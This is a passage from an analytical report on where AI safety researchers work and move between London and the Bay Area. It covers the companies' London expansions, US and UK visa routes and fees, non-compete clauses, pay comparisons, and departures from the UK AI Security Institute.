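| Someone in Britain who would have stayed anyway | 55 | No change |

The company could truthfully announce 100 new jobs, even though only ten people had moved from the Bay Area. Britain would have 45 more safety researchers than without the office. British employers would lose 70 people to the company, but 15 of them would have left the country anyway, so the office would cause 55 of those losses.

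If some of the recruits came from finance or had just finished a physics doctorate, the field would grow by more than 45 people without anyone else moving to another country.

People who stay because of a London job are the hardest to count, because nobody can observe what they would have done without it. A company could ask its recruits whether they had offers abroad, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes such data or says where its London staff lived before joining.

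The companies' stated reasons for expanding suggest that they mostly want to hire people already in Britain. OpenAI cited Britain's "world-class talent" in machine learning and the sciences, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026). The coding company Cursor chose London for its European headquarters partly because of its deep talent pool, as Tabahriti reported in *AI coding startup Cursor, courted by SpaceX, picks London as European hub*. The local supply of engineers would matter much less if the companies mainly planned to relocate Californians.

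### How many of the new jobs are in safety?

Both companies' London offices were small until recently. The 2024 figures here come from their British accounts and the rest from company statements.

| Company | London or UK staff, 2024 | London staff, April 2026 | Researchers in London, early 2026 | Places in the new office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 43 | More than 200 | About 60 in safety | About 800 |
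| OpenAI | 55 | About 200 | About 30 in all fields | 544 |

The Anthropic figures come from a statement by Pip White, one of the company's regional heads, in TahawulTech's *Anthropic AI plans UK expansion*. By these figures, about 30% of the London staff were safety researchers, which is a high proportion for an office that also sells to businesses. But White may have counted people who work on preventing misuse of Anthropic's products as well as alignment researchers.

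OpenAI had about 30 researchers in London in February 2026, Tech.eu reported. In April the company said it had about 200 staff there in total, working in research, engineering, customer support, policy and sales, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. So only about 15% were researchers, and OpenAI didn't say how many of those worked on safety. ITPro's *‘A huge vote of confidence’* reported that OpenAI said its London staff would help develop safe models as part of a broader role in building its most advanced systems. Some of the London team worked on the coding assistant Codex.

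Neither company has published a full breakdown of its London jobs. Osborne Clarke (2026), the law firm that advised OpenAI on its lease, listed the teams that would use the new office. Research and engineering were on the list, but so were customer support, start-ups, policy, communications, marketing and sales. In 2025 Anthropic planned more than 100 new European jobs, mainly in Dublin and London, to serve its growing number of European customers. These covered sales, engineering, research and business operations. (Researchers who want to work for Anthropic in Europe don't have to choose London either, because the company also opened a small research office in Zurich.)

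Office capacity is a poor guide to future safety hiring. If Anthropic filled all 800 places in London and safety researchers remained 30% of the staff, it would have about 240 of them, up from about 60 in April. If all the new places went to sales and engineering, the number would stay at 60. Anthropic has warned London applicants that its San Francisco alignment teams have priority, which is a reason to expect fewer than 240. If OpenAI filled its London office and researchers remained the same share of its staff, it would have about 80 researchers, including those who don't work on safety.

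The new places will also take time to fill. OpenAI's office is due to open in 2027, although *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) described it as already open in June 2026.

London's wider AI industry is growing fast. According to Constantin, AI companies signed for 565,000 square feet of office space in London in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025. At the density of OpenAI's office, about 163 square feet per person, the space leased in those four months would hold almost 3,500 people. Cursor plans to hire about 200, and Jeff Bezos's AI company, Project Prometheus, is also planning a large London office, according to *Anthropic lands in London as AI-powered coding—and the anxieties around it—go mainstream* (Nolan, 2026). These jobs are mostly for engineers and sales staff, but they matter to safety employers because they increase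 demand for people who can build and test AI systems.

Google DeepMind employs about 2,000 people in Britain, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI filled every place in their new offices, together they would have about two-thirds as many.

### Why the companies are expanding

Politics may have contributed to Anthropic's expansion in London. British officials had been trying to attract the company after its tensions with the US government, according to City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub*. The company also had commercial reasons to expand, since British chief executives were very interested in its newest models. A larger London office gives Anthropic somewhere to put staff if its relations with Washington get worse, but the company hasn't announced any plan to move its Californian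 researchers.

RTÉ reported that in April 2026 OpenAI paused its main British data centre project, blaming regulation and high energy costs, and announced the permanent London office a week later. Expensive electricity needn't stop a company from employing researchers in London, because they can use computers in another country.

### People who came to London

Neel Nanda is probably the best-known safety researcher to have moved from a San Francisco company to a London one. He works on mechanistic interpretability, which examines a neural network's internals to work out what algorithms it has learned. He finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020 and was about to work in finance, according to The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*. Instead he did several research internships and then joined Anthropic, where he worked with Chris Olah, who led much of the field's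 early research. According to AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, he left to work independently and was about to join DeepMind's language model interpretability team.

Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that he ended up running the DeepMind team "by accident". He had expected to be an individual researcher, but the team's leader stepped down a few months after he arrived and he gradually took over. At 26, with only an undergraduate degree, he was leading one of the main teams in his field.

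His case is evidence that moving to London can help a safety researcher's career, though he was lucky that there was a vacancy. The team most likely attracted him, since DeepMind had a group working on exactly his subject. His friends and contacts from his time at Cambridge probably also made it easier to return.

A single return like this can affect more than one job, because the researcher may also mentor others. Nanda had mentored about 50 people over four years. By his interviewer's count, about seven of them were doing important work at frontier AI companies and several had important government or regulatory roles. He does most of this mentoring through MATS, which has fellows in Berkeley as well as London, so Britain doesn't get all the benefit.

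Mrinank Sharma's return had less to do with a new job. Sharma has an engineering degree from Cambridge and a machine-learning doctorate from Oxford, according to the Northeast Herald, and worked on safeguards at Anthropic before resigning on 9 February 2026. In his resignation letter, he warned that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI and biological weapons, and wrote about how hard it was to let values guide actions. He planned to move back to Britain and spend time on writing and poetry. He would appear in migration figures as a returning British-trained researcher, but Britain will gain a safety researcher only if he goes back to the field.

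Government work has also attracted people from the companies. Jade Leung joined AISI from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving joined it from DeepMind. All of these people are prominent, and someone who transferred from San Francisco to a London office to be near their parents probably wouldn't appear in interviews or news reports.

### Why people might choose London

Family may bring a British researcher home from San Francisco, but Irving explains in *Reflections on AISI* that it is also his reason for going back to the Bay Area. Before Anthropic and OpenAI had London offices, a researcher at either company who wanted to live near relatives in Britain usually had to find another employer. Now they may be able to transfer. An Anthropic researcher with a small child has about as much money left after tax, rent and childcare in London as in San Francisco, so the move needn't lower the family's standard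 of living. The new offices could therefore bring more people back, even though the companies opened them mainly for other reasons.

The clearest recent evidence of researchers moving to Britain for political reasons comes from outside AI safety. Hamilton (2026), in *After Trump's re-election, these U.S. scientists found jobs in the U.K*, reported that Tamara Swaab, Ron Mangun and Megan Peters, who study the mind and brain, were leaving the United States for British universities. Britain was recruiting scientists from abroad, and American researchers faced cuts to public funding.

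Companies or private donors pay most Bay Area safety researchers, so cuts to federal science grants affect them much less than they affect university laboratories. Some may dislike the political climate enough to leave, but three neuroscientists changing universities don't show that AI safety researchers are doing the same.

Moving to London also doesn't necessarily take a researcher away from American politics. Nolan reported that DeepMind staff sought union recognition in 2026 amid concern about how the US and Israeli governments were using the company's technology for defence and intelligence. DeepMind declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to formal talks. Someone who left a Californian company over military work could face the same problem at an American-owned laboratory in London, so AISI or a nonprofit might suit them better.

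Quality of life is harder to assess because it could favour either city. One researcher may prefer London's public transport and theatres, while another may prefer California's weather and mountains.

London's growing cluster of employers is a more specific attraction. NDTV reported that Anthropic's new office is in the Knowledge Quarter, an area around King's Cross where Meta, OpenAI, DeepMind and the British AI companies Wayve and Synthesia also have offices. A researcher who moves from San Francisco and dislikes the new job could find another without moving house, and a partner who works in technology would have more choice too. In this respect the American companies are helping London catch up with the Bay Area.

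### What the offices cost British employers

A foreign company's London office can keep a researcher in Britain and still weaken a British team. If someone leaves AISI for Anthropic's London office, Britain has as many safety researchers as before, but AISI has one fewer. If that person would otherwise have gone to San Francisco, AISI would have lost them anyway, and Britain is better off with the London office.

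The government can collect more tax when a researcher leaves AISI for a private lab in London. A researcher at the top of AISI's scale earns £145,000 and pays about £56,400 a year in income tax and National Insurance. On Anthropic's minimum salary for alignment researchers in London, the same person would pay about £110,400, which is £54,000 more. The government could also use the £145,000 salary to hire a replacement. If the researcher moved to San Francisco instead, Britain would normally collect nothing from their new salary.

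But a replacement may not be as good, and the extra tax doesn't go to AISI. At AISI, the researcher could test models from several companies and advise ministers on the results. At Anthropic, they would mostly study the company's own models, and the company would decide how much to publish. Their research there might do more to make those models safe, but the government would have less in-house expertise for checking what companies tell it.

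When researchers leave public work but stay in London, less is lost than if they moved to California. They can still meet former colleagues and speak at local seminars, and they could return to public work later without uprooting a family. Researchers who settle in Berkeley can do these things too, but much less often.

These moves don't appear in migration figures, and they aren't limited to researchers. Matt Clifford, who designed the government's AI strategy, resigned in September 2026 as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, to take a role at Anthropic. According to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026), an MP had raised a concern about a conflict of interest. Clifford isn't a safety researcher and the agency isn't a safety organisation, but his case shows how an American company can recruit from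 British public life without anyone moving to California.

#### What start-ups report

British start-ups face the same competition, and some have raised pay sharply. Mehan (2026) wrote in *Why London's AI engineers are worth £360,000+* that his recruitment company, Jack & Jill, had raised its minimum salary for engineers to £240,000 and then, nine months later, to £360,000. The new minimum is about two and a half times the top of AISI's pay scale. Mehan argued that American companies once opened London offices mainly for sales but now come for engineers, and that their pay has raised the minimum engineers expect.

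Mehan's own data suggest a much smaller change in the market. Engineers' pay expectations on Jack & Jill's hiring marketplace had risen by around 10% in Britain, while the company raised its own minimum by 50%. Most of the company's increase probably reflects its strategy of paying a very small team far more than other employers do, which few start-ups could copy. Mehan's business also makes money from recruitment, so he has an interest in persuading employers that talent is scarce.

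In the same data, salary expectations rose by almost 20% in the United States. If engineers in both countries had started from the same level, American expectations would now be about 9% higher. The new offices are probably making London engineers more expensive, but the gap with American pay in the wider market has still grown. Anthropic's alignment salaries are unusual in having stayed close to equal in the two cities.

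Constantin also says the American expansion is squeezing local start-ups by driving up pay for the people they need. A start-up with investors can offer shares or hire fewer, better-paid engineers, as Mehan does. A nonprofit may have to wait for its next grant before it can raise salaries. Each departure also hurts a small safety organisation more. A team of six that loses one person loses a sixth of its staff and perhaps the only person who understands a particular experiment.

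Training more people would ease the shortage only slowly. If Anthropic did add 180 safety researchers in London, that would be as many people as six full ARENA courses train, and not everyone who takes the course stays in Britain. Those who stay need a few years of experience before they can replace the people companies most want to hire.

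## How do visas and employment contracts affect the moves?

The main obstacle for a London researcher who wants to join a Bay Area company is usually the American visa, because the most common work visa depends on a yearly lottery. Research nonprofits can often hire outside the lottery. Moving to London involves no lottery and usually takes weeks, though it costs thousands of pounds in fees. Contracts mostly affect people leaving London companies, who may have to wait months before joining a rival.

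### The H-1B lottery

The H-1B is a temporary visa for jobs that require highly specialised knowledge and at least a bachelor's degree, as the US Department of Labor explains. The employer applies, so the researcher needs a job offer first. For most companies, the process has four steps:

1. In March, the employer registers the researcher online and pays $215, as set out in USCIS's *FY 2027 H-1B Cap Initial Registration Period Opens on March 4* (2026). (USCIS is the US immigration agency.)
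2. By the end of March, USCIS draws the winners.
3. From 1 April, the employer has at least 90 days to file a full petition for each winner.
4. The researcher applies for the visa at a US embassy or consulate and can start work on 1 October at the earliest.

The law allows 65,000 H-1B visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with a master's degree or higher from an American university. A doctorate from Oxford or Cambridge doesn't count towards the extra 20,000.

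Since 2026 the H-1B visa lottery has favoured higher pay. Applicants get between one and four entries, rising with each of four official wage levels. The levels depend on local pay for the occupation, and Anthropic's minimum salary of $350,000 in San Francisco would probably put an alignment researcher at or near the top level.

USCIS filled all its H-1B places for the current year by July, and the next registration opens in early 2027, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A Londoner who gets a company offer in December 2026 therefore can't start on a new H-1B until October 2027, or until October 2028 if they lose the draw.

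### The $100,000 fee and its possible successor

Most employers pay about $3,380 in standard government fees for an H-1B visa. In September 2025 President Trump added a $100,000 fee (about £75,500) for new workers outside the United States, which would include almost anyone hired from London.

The fee is blocked for now, after a federal judge in Massachusetts struck it down on 8 June 2026 in a case brought by 20 states. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the judge found that the fee was a tax, which only Congress can impose, and that the agencies had skipped the public consultation the law requires. The ruling also protects employers that weren't part of the case, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

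The government appealed and was briefly allowed to keep collecting the fee. An appeals court ended that reprieve on 24 July, finding that the administration was unlikely to win (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then agreed to stop collecting the fee while the ruling stands (Adams and Reese, 2026, *Yet Another $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee Update*).

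The $100,000 H-1B fee could still return. According to Brown Immigration Law's *President Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Fee Proclamation Through 2027* (2025, updated September 2026), Trump has extended the fee to September 2027, and the appeal will probably continue into that year. Another federal court, in Washington, upheld the fee in December 2025, and that ruling is also under appeal. The Supreme Court may have to decide whether the fee is legal.

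DHS has proposed a separate fee of $103,265 (about £78,000) on every petition that goes through the lottery. DHS says this fee relies on a different legal authority, so a final court ruling against the $100,000 fee wouldn't necessarily block it. If the new fee takes effect before April 2027, it could apply to the next lottery winners.

The employer would pay the proposed fee once for each new recruit, and a large AI company could afford it. The fee is about 30% of Anthropic's minimum salary for alignment roles in San Francisco. A start-up might well choose someone who already has the right to work in America over a Londoner.

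### Ways around the lottery

Universities, nonprofit research organisations and government research bodies can apply for an H-1B at any time of year, without entering the lottery. A charity that mainly campaigns or gives out grants might not qualify for one of these exemptions. Nonprofits that don't qualify would have to pay the proposed fee, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

METR seems to qualify for an exemption from the H-1B cap. In its job listings, METR (2026) tells engineering applicants that it can "likely sponsor a cap-exempt H-1B visa", and says elsewhere that its nonprofit status lets it avoid the lottery. It is much less willing to sponsor people for non-technical jobs.

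According to the American Institute of Physics, the $100,000 fee introduced in 2025 had no general exception for employers exempt from the visa lottery, such as METR, but the proposed $103,265 fee includes one. If the government wins its appeal, a Berkeley nonprofit could again owe $100,000 for hiring someone from London, unless DHS grants an exception in the national interest.

The O-1 visa is not subject to the lottery or the two large fees. It is for people with "extraordinary ability", which a scientist can show with a major international award or by meeting at least three of eight criteria. The criteria include published research, reviewing other people's work, original contributions of major significance, a critical role at a distinguished organisation and high pay. An established researcher may meet several of them easily. Someone who has published mainly on online forums, as many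 people in AI safety have, will find it harder, even if colleagues regard the work as excellent.

A company can also transfer its own staff on an L-1 visa. The researcher must have worked for the company abroad for at least one continuous year in the previous three, and must be a manager or have specialised knowledge of the company's work. Researchers who are changing employers cannot use this route.

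| Route | Lottery | Usual government fees | Rough time from offer to arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B, company | Yes | $3,600 | 10 months from December 2026, if selected |
| H-1B, exempt research nonprofit | No | $960 | 2–4 months |
| O-1, company | No | $1,700 | 2–5 months |
| L-1, company transfer | No | $2,500 | 2–4 months, after a year's employment |

The times are estimates for cases where the employer pays another $2,965 for USCIS to act on the petition within 15 working days. Much of the time is spent gathering documents and getting a visa appointment. Lawyers' fees are extra and often exceed the government fees, especially for an O-1. Some nationalities have other options, such as the E-3 for Australians, but British citizens have no equivalent work visa.

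For couples, the partner's right to work can matter more than the fees. The spouse of an L-1 holder can work in the United States. The spouse of an H-1B holder usually can't until the family is far along in applying for permanent residence, and the spouse of an O-1 holder can't work at all on a dependent visa. A partner who earns £50,000 in London might have to give up that income for years.

### Getting permission to work in London

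British and Irish citizens need no visa to come back. An American usually chooses between two routes.

The Global Talent visa is for leaders or potential leaders in research and technology. Applicants normally get an endorsement from an approved body, such as the Royal Society or UK Research and Innovation, before applying for the visa. Endorsement can take about a week to two months, and the visa decision usually takes about three more weeks. Most versions of the route don't require a job offer. Holders can change employers or start an organisation without asking the Home Office, which is useful in a field where small nonprofits often depend on short grants.

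The Skilled Worker visa ties the researcher to an employer with a sponsor licence. The job must generally pay at least £41,700 or the official rate for the occupation, whichever is higher. All of AISI's advertised research salaries are well above £41,700. AISI has encouraged people to apply even if they don't meet the civil service's usual nationality rules, though security checks may still rule some out. A visa decision usually takes about three weeks once the employer has issued its sponsorship certificate.

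The health surcharge is most of the cost of a UK visa to the researcher. It is £1,035 a year for each adult, payable in advance. For a five-year stay, a single researcher pays a total of about £6,000 for a Global Talent visa or £6,800 for a Skilled Worker visa. A couple with one child would pay about £14,200 for five years of the health surcharge alone. For a Skilled Worker visa, a large employer may also pay about £7,100, mostly for a skills charge from which some research occupations are exempt.

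Many employers reimburse these costs. Even without reimbursement, the total for one researcher is less than a tenth of the $100,000 H-1B fee. The more important difference is certainty, because an applicant who meets the rules for a Skilled Worker visa doesn't also have to be selected in a lottery.

#### The longer wait for permanent residence

Britain lets most Skilled Workers apply for permanent residence, or "settlement", after five years. Global Talent holders can apply after three or five years, depending on their endorsement. In November 2025 the government proposed a standard wait of ten years, with shorter waits for people it especially wants to keep. The consultation closed on 12 February 2026, and the final rules could differ from the proposal.

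| Researcher | Wait before the reform | Wait under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Global Talent visa | 3 or 5 years | 3 years |
| Skilled Worker earning at least £125,140 for three years | 5 years | 3 years |
| Skilled Worker earning at least £50,270 for three years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Skilled Worker in a graduate job, earning less | 5 years | 10 years |

These waits are minimums, because the proposal also sets conditions on matters such as English and criminal records. For well-paid researchers, the reform would leave the wait unchanged or shorten it. Everyone on Anthropic's London alignment range would earn enough to qualify after three years. An AISI team lead on £125,000 would miss the higher threshold by £140 and wait two years longer than a colleague on £126,000.

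Junior researchers at charities and universities could lose the most. The Alan Turing Institute's research associates start on £46,415, so someone who stayed at that salary on a Skilled Worker visa could wait ten years for settlement. That would be a strong reason to apply for a Global Talent visa or find a better-paid job, and it could plausibly affect whether someone at that stage of their career settles in Britain.

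### Leaving a London employer

British employment contracts can delay a departure by requiring a long notice period. The legal minimum for an employee is one week after a month in the job, but contracts for skilled jobs often require one to three months, and senior ones sometimes six. If the contract allows it, the employer can put the person on "garden leave" during that time, which means they stay on full pay but do no work and can't start the new job.

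After the job has ended, a non-compete clause bars the leaver from working for a rival for a set time, commonly three to 12 months. British law doesn't require employers to pay anything during that period, though some do.

British courts presume that a non-compete clause is unenforceable unless it protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and goes no further than is reasonable. If a clause is too wide, judges can delete the excessive words and enforce the rest. The Supreme Court did this in *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019), where a recruitment firm's six-month restriction stopped a former employee from holding even a small number of shares in a competitor.

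Among London's AI companies, Google DeepMind has the best-documented use of non-competes. Business Insider reported in April 2025, citing former employees, that DeepMind had used non-competes of six months for some researchers and a year for some senior staff, and had paid them during that time. Google said it used the clauses selectively to protect its legitimate interests. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had joined Microsoft, wrote publicly that DeepMind staff were contacting him in despair about how to escape their contracts.

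None of this shows how many safety researchers have such clauses. Even on full pay, a year is a long time to be away from a field in which the leading models change every few months, and a rival may not hold a job open that long.

#### California's rule

California voids nearly all employee non-competes, and since January 2024 its law has explicitly covered those contracts regardless of where and when they were signed. A researcher leaving Anthropic for OpenAI in San Francisco can therefore normally start as soon as they like, though they must still keep their old employer's trade secrets confidential.

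California's law against non-competes helps someone leaving London but doesn't guarantee that they can make the move. A British employer could ask a British court to stop them, and that court wouldn't have to follow Californian law. However, the order would be much harder to enforce against someone already living in San Francisco. A non-compete could therefore make a job in California safer to accept than one with a rival in London. Most people would probably rather negotiate a shorter restriction than litigate in two legal systems.

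#### Leaving AISI

Under the civil service's business appointment rules, some government researchers need approval before taking an outside job, and the government can impose a waiting period or limit what they work on there. The rules are strictest for the most senior officials, but they can also cover junior staff who have had official dealings with the new employer or seen its competitors' secrets. An AISI researcher who has tested unreleased models from several companies could easily fall into that group. The rules apply equally to jobs at Anthropic's London and San Francisco offices.

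#### British reform

In 2023 the Conservative government proposed limiting non-competes to three months, but it never passed the law. In November 2025 the Labour government opened a consultation on several options: a limit on length, a complete ban, a ban for people below a certain salary, or that partial ban combined with a limit on length for everyone else. The consultation closed in February 2026. The Employment Rights Act 2025, Labour's main employment law, didn't restrict non-competes.

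Of these options, a ban limited to lower-paid staff would probably not help a DeepMind researcher, while a three-month limit would cut a one-year restriction by nine months. Employers could respond by writing longer notice periods into contracts, but researchers would at least be guaranteed pay while they waited.

### From a London company to a Berkeley nonprofit

Suppose a British citizen earns £260,000 as a safety researcher at a London AI company, with three months' notice and a six-month non-compete, and METR offers them a technical job at $285,548 (about £215,700). That offer is the bottom of METR's advertised range for a cloud infrastructure engineer, which goes up to $428,581.

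METR can file an H-1B petition immediately. Preparing it should take a month, USCIS approval three weeks, and the visa appointment and return of the passport another month. Government fees total about $4,100, including those for a faster decision and the visa application. A cautious researcher would resign only after USCIS approves the petition and get the visa during their notice period, so the move would take about five months.

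| Barrier | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| H-1B through an exempt nonprofit | About 3 months | $4,100, mostly paid by METR |
| Notice period | 3 months, partly overlapping with the visa | None, because salary continues |
| Non-compete, if it covers METR | 6 months after notice ends | Up to £108,000 in delayed METR salary |
| The $100,000 fee, if it returns | No fixed delay | £75,500, paid by METR |
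| Lottery, if the nonprofit weren't exempt | 10 months or more | About $3,600, plus $103,265 if the proposed fee takes effect |

The non-compete could be this researcher's longest and most expensive barrier. It would stretch the move to about 11 months, and if the old employer paid nothing during the non-compete, the researcher would lose half a year of METR's salary. But METR studies dangerous capabilities and doesn't sell a rival AI model, so the old employer might struggle to show that METR is a competitor. Whether the clause applies would depend on its wording. If it doesn't apply, the notice period and the visa take about the same time, and neither costs the researcher much.

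The larger financial loss would probably come from the new job. The researcher's salary would fall by about £44,300 a year at the market exchange rate, and they would forfeit any shares they hadn't yet earned. But a single AISI researcher who took the same job would be better off financially, because METR's offer is well above the roughly $201,000 that matches the top of AISI's pay scale.

A researcher on an H-1B from an exempt nonprofit could face visa problems again when moving to a company. For example, a METR researcher who wanted to join Anthropic in San Francisco would normally have to enter the lottery or qualify for an O-1. The $100,000 fee generally wouldn't apply to someone already working legally in the United States, but the proposed $103,265 fee would.

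## Is Britain losing its senior safety researchers because of pay?

AISI lost its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, in 2026, but neither departure is good evidence that low pay is driving senior researchers out of Britain. Irving left for family reasons and Leung for personal ones, and both kept advisory roles at the institute. Pay more plausibly explains why colleagues joined Irving's new nonprofit in Berkeley. The nonprofit pays far more than AISI, and pays the most to people who work in California.

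### Four tests

The claim that pay is draining Britain of senior safety researchers combines four smaller claims, any of which could be false:

1. Senior researchers leave faster than junior ones.
2. They go to California and not to other employers in London.
3. Pay is a main cause.
4. Their posts stay empty or go to less experienced people.

If people at every level leave at the same rate, AISI has a general turnover problem. If seniors move to Anthropic's London office, they leave AISI but stay in Britain. If they leave for family reasons, more money won't keep many of them. And if AISI quickly hires equally good successors, a departure causes little more than a few months of disruption.

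### Who left AISI

| Person | Work at AISI | Next job | Where the new employer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist | Co-founder and chief scientist, Resolution | Berkeley |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | Vice-chair of AISI, part-time fellow at Stanford | London and California |
| Jacob Pfau | Alignment research | Co-founder, Resolution | Berkeley |
| Alex Holness-Tofts | Strategy and operations, Alignment Project | Co-founder, Resolution | Berkeley |
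| Peter Wallich | Senior AI risk adviser | Research programme manager, Constellation Institute | United States |
| Tom Reed | Testing models before release | GovAI, then 80,000 Hours | London |

Irving studied at Stanford, worked at Google Brain, led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and left DeepMind for AISI in December 2023. In May 2026 he announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was going back to the Bay Area. He called AISI his favourite job to date, said he had mixed feelings about leaving, and invited experienced research directors to replace him, but he didn't mention pay.

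Leung held two full-time posts at once, as AISI's chief technology officer and as the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both at the end of September because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She is now AISI's vice-chair and advises the government's AI Taskforce on security. Her Stanford fellowship is at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre. The Cabinet Office didn't say where she would live.

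The other four are less prominent. Holness-Tofts ran strategy and operations for AISI's £30 million Alignment Project, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts* profile, so he is more an organiser than a researcher. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes Wallich as a former adviser who now mentors safety researchers in Britain and the United States. Reed described his career when he introduced himself as a podcast host for 80,000 Hours. Wallich and Reed may have left AISI before 2026.

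### What Resolution offers

Resolution is a nonprofit that researches how to prevent AI systems that are much more capable than people from pursuing harmful goals. Irving and six others founded it in 2026, originally as Sequent Research. Three of the seven came from AISI and four from Timaeus, a small research group that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks learn. According to Resolution's launch announcement, more members of AISI's alignment team then joined.

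The founders planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. A later advert, Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Operations Staff*, describes an organisation growing to more than 60 people in six months. Most will work together in Berkeley, and some researchers will work remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

So a researcher can leave AISI for Resolution without leaving London, but will earn much less than colleagues in Berkeley. These are the salaries in the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer* listing:

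| Level | Remote | Berkeley | Remote pay as a share of Berkeley pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| L3 | $141,000 (£106,500) | $236,000 (£178,300) | 60% |
| L4 | $208,000 (£157,100) | $346,000 (£261,400) | 60% |
| L5 | $270,000 (£204,000) | $451,000 (£340,700) | 60% |
| L6 | $402,000 (£303,700) | $670,000 (£506,100) | 60% |
| L7 | $738,000 (£557,500) | $930,000 (£702,500) | 79% |

The same Berkeley salaries apply to scientists. According to Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* advert, people who can complete a well-defined project on their own usually start at L3 or L4, and those who can lead a larger, less defined area start at L5. An AISI team lead would probably be at L5 or above. Resolution's L4 salary is nearly as high as Anthropic's minimum for alignment researchers in San Francisco, but Resolution is a nonprofit and can't offer shares.

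Support staff at Resolution can earn more than AISI's top researchers. Resolution's operations job pays $198,000 (about £149,600), while AISI's pay scale for technical staff stops at £145,000.

#### Place matters more than employer

Anthropic pays safety researchers about the same salary in London and San Francisco, but pay at Resolution depends heavily on location. The figures below are for a single researcher at the top of AISI's pay scale who could join Resolution at L5, either remotely from London or in Berkeley. They use the rent and health costs from the earlier San Francisco budget and assume that Resolution's London staff pay tax as ordinary employees.

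| Job | Salary | Take-home pay | Left after rent and health costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, top of the scale | £145,000 | £88,600 | £62,200 |
| Resolution L5, remote from London | £204,000 | £119,900 | £93,500 |
| Resolution L5, Berkeley | £340,700 | £206,800 | £168,700 |

This researcher would gain about £31,000 a year by changing employer within London, and another £75,000 by also moving to Berkeley. If everything else costs $1.50 in Berkeley for every £1 it costs in London (the price index of 1.5 used earlier), the Berkeley job still leaves about £149,000 at London prices.

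Resolution also considers remote work only in exceptional cases, so its pay scale and hiring policy both encourage people to work in California. Its pay scale is the clearest example of pay that could draw a safety researcher out of Britain and not just out of government. But the discount is for working remotely, not for living in London, so someone working from home in Ohio would presumably get the same lower salary.

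### Do senior researchers leave faster?

Comparing exit rates requires knowing how many people AISI employs at each level and how many leave in a year. AISI doesn't seem to publish either figure, and a list of known departures is a poor substitute because prominent people's departures attract more attention.

Suppose AISI has ten senior researchers and 90 junior ones, and that two seniors and 18 juniors leave in a year, which is 20% of each group. If only the senior departures reached the news, anyone counting reported departures would conclude that seniors were leaving while juniors stayed.

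Two departures in a group of ten could also be due to chance. If each of the ten had a 10% chance of leaving in any year, two or more would leave in about one year out of four. This calculation assumes people decide independently, but the founders of Resolution planned their departure together. One new organisation can therefore cause a bad year without any lasting change in how attractive AISI is.

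One good reason to expect senior researchers to leave faster from now on is that Resolution plans to hire experienced researchers and, for the moment, nobody who needs much mentoring. It said this could worsen the shortage of experienced people and reduce opportunities for beginners. AISI's junior researchers get fewer such offers, though some probably have fixed-term contracts and will leave when those end, whatever they are paid.

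#### How exit rates compound

A modest difference in yearly exit rates produces a large difference in how many people remain after a few years. If a fixed share *r* of a group leaves each year, the share remaining after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. The rates below are illustrations, not estimates for AISI.

| Yearly losses | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Hires a year to keep a team of 20 |
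|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 2 |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 33% | 4 |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 17% | 6 |

With annual losses of 10%, most of the people who started together are still there after five years, compared with about one in six at 30%. If the employer keeps the team the same size by replacing everyone who leaves, the three-year column also gives the share of staff who will eventually have at least three years' experience in the job. Raising annual losses from 10% to 20% therefore reduces that share from about three-quarters to about half, even though vacancies are filled quickly.

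Slow hiring makes departures more damaging. A team of 20 that loses four people a year and takes six months to replace each one has two empty posts on average.

AISI launched in November 2023, so nobody can have worked there for five years yet. Irving's two years would be a short stay in an ordinary government department, but he was at AISI for most of its existence.

### Do they go to California?

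Irving left Britain, but he is an odd example of the country losing talent. He trained at Stanford, so a count of British-trained emigrants would leave him out. He was already an experienced researcher and had worked in the Bay Area when he came to London, where he helped build a new institute before going home.

Pfau and Holness-Tofts joined Resolution, a Berkeley organisation, but they may not have moved there, since it has remote staff in London. The same is true of the other alignment researchers who followed. Leung kept a British government role and added an American one. Reed went to two London nonprofits. So of the two clearly senior people in the group, one went to California and the other now has a part-time job there.

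The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. People who leave AISI for Anthropic or DeepMind in London rarely announce it in a blog post, and they aren't founding organisations, so no launch announcement mentions their time at AISI. A list built from public statements will therefore exaggerate the share of leavers who go to Berkeley. American companies are hiring quickly in London, and more AISI researchers may well move to their offices there than to California.

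#### The rest of London

AISI is also only one of London's safety employers, so Irving's and Leung's departures aren't evidence that Google DeepMind or Anthropic's London office is losing its safety leaders.

London's research groups could lose senior people without anyone resigning. In late 2026, Apollo Research, which started in London, was advertising a job studying deceptive AI systems in either London or San Francisco. If its staff can transfer between the two cities, or if it hires its next leaders in California, a larger share of its senior jobs could end up there.

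### Is pay a main cause?

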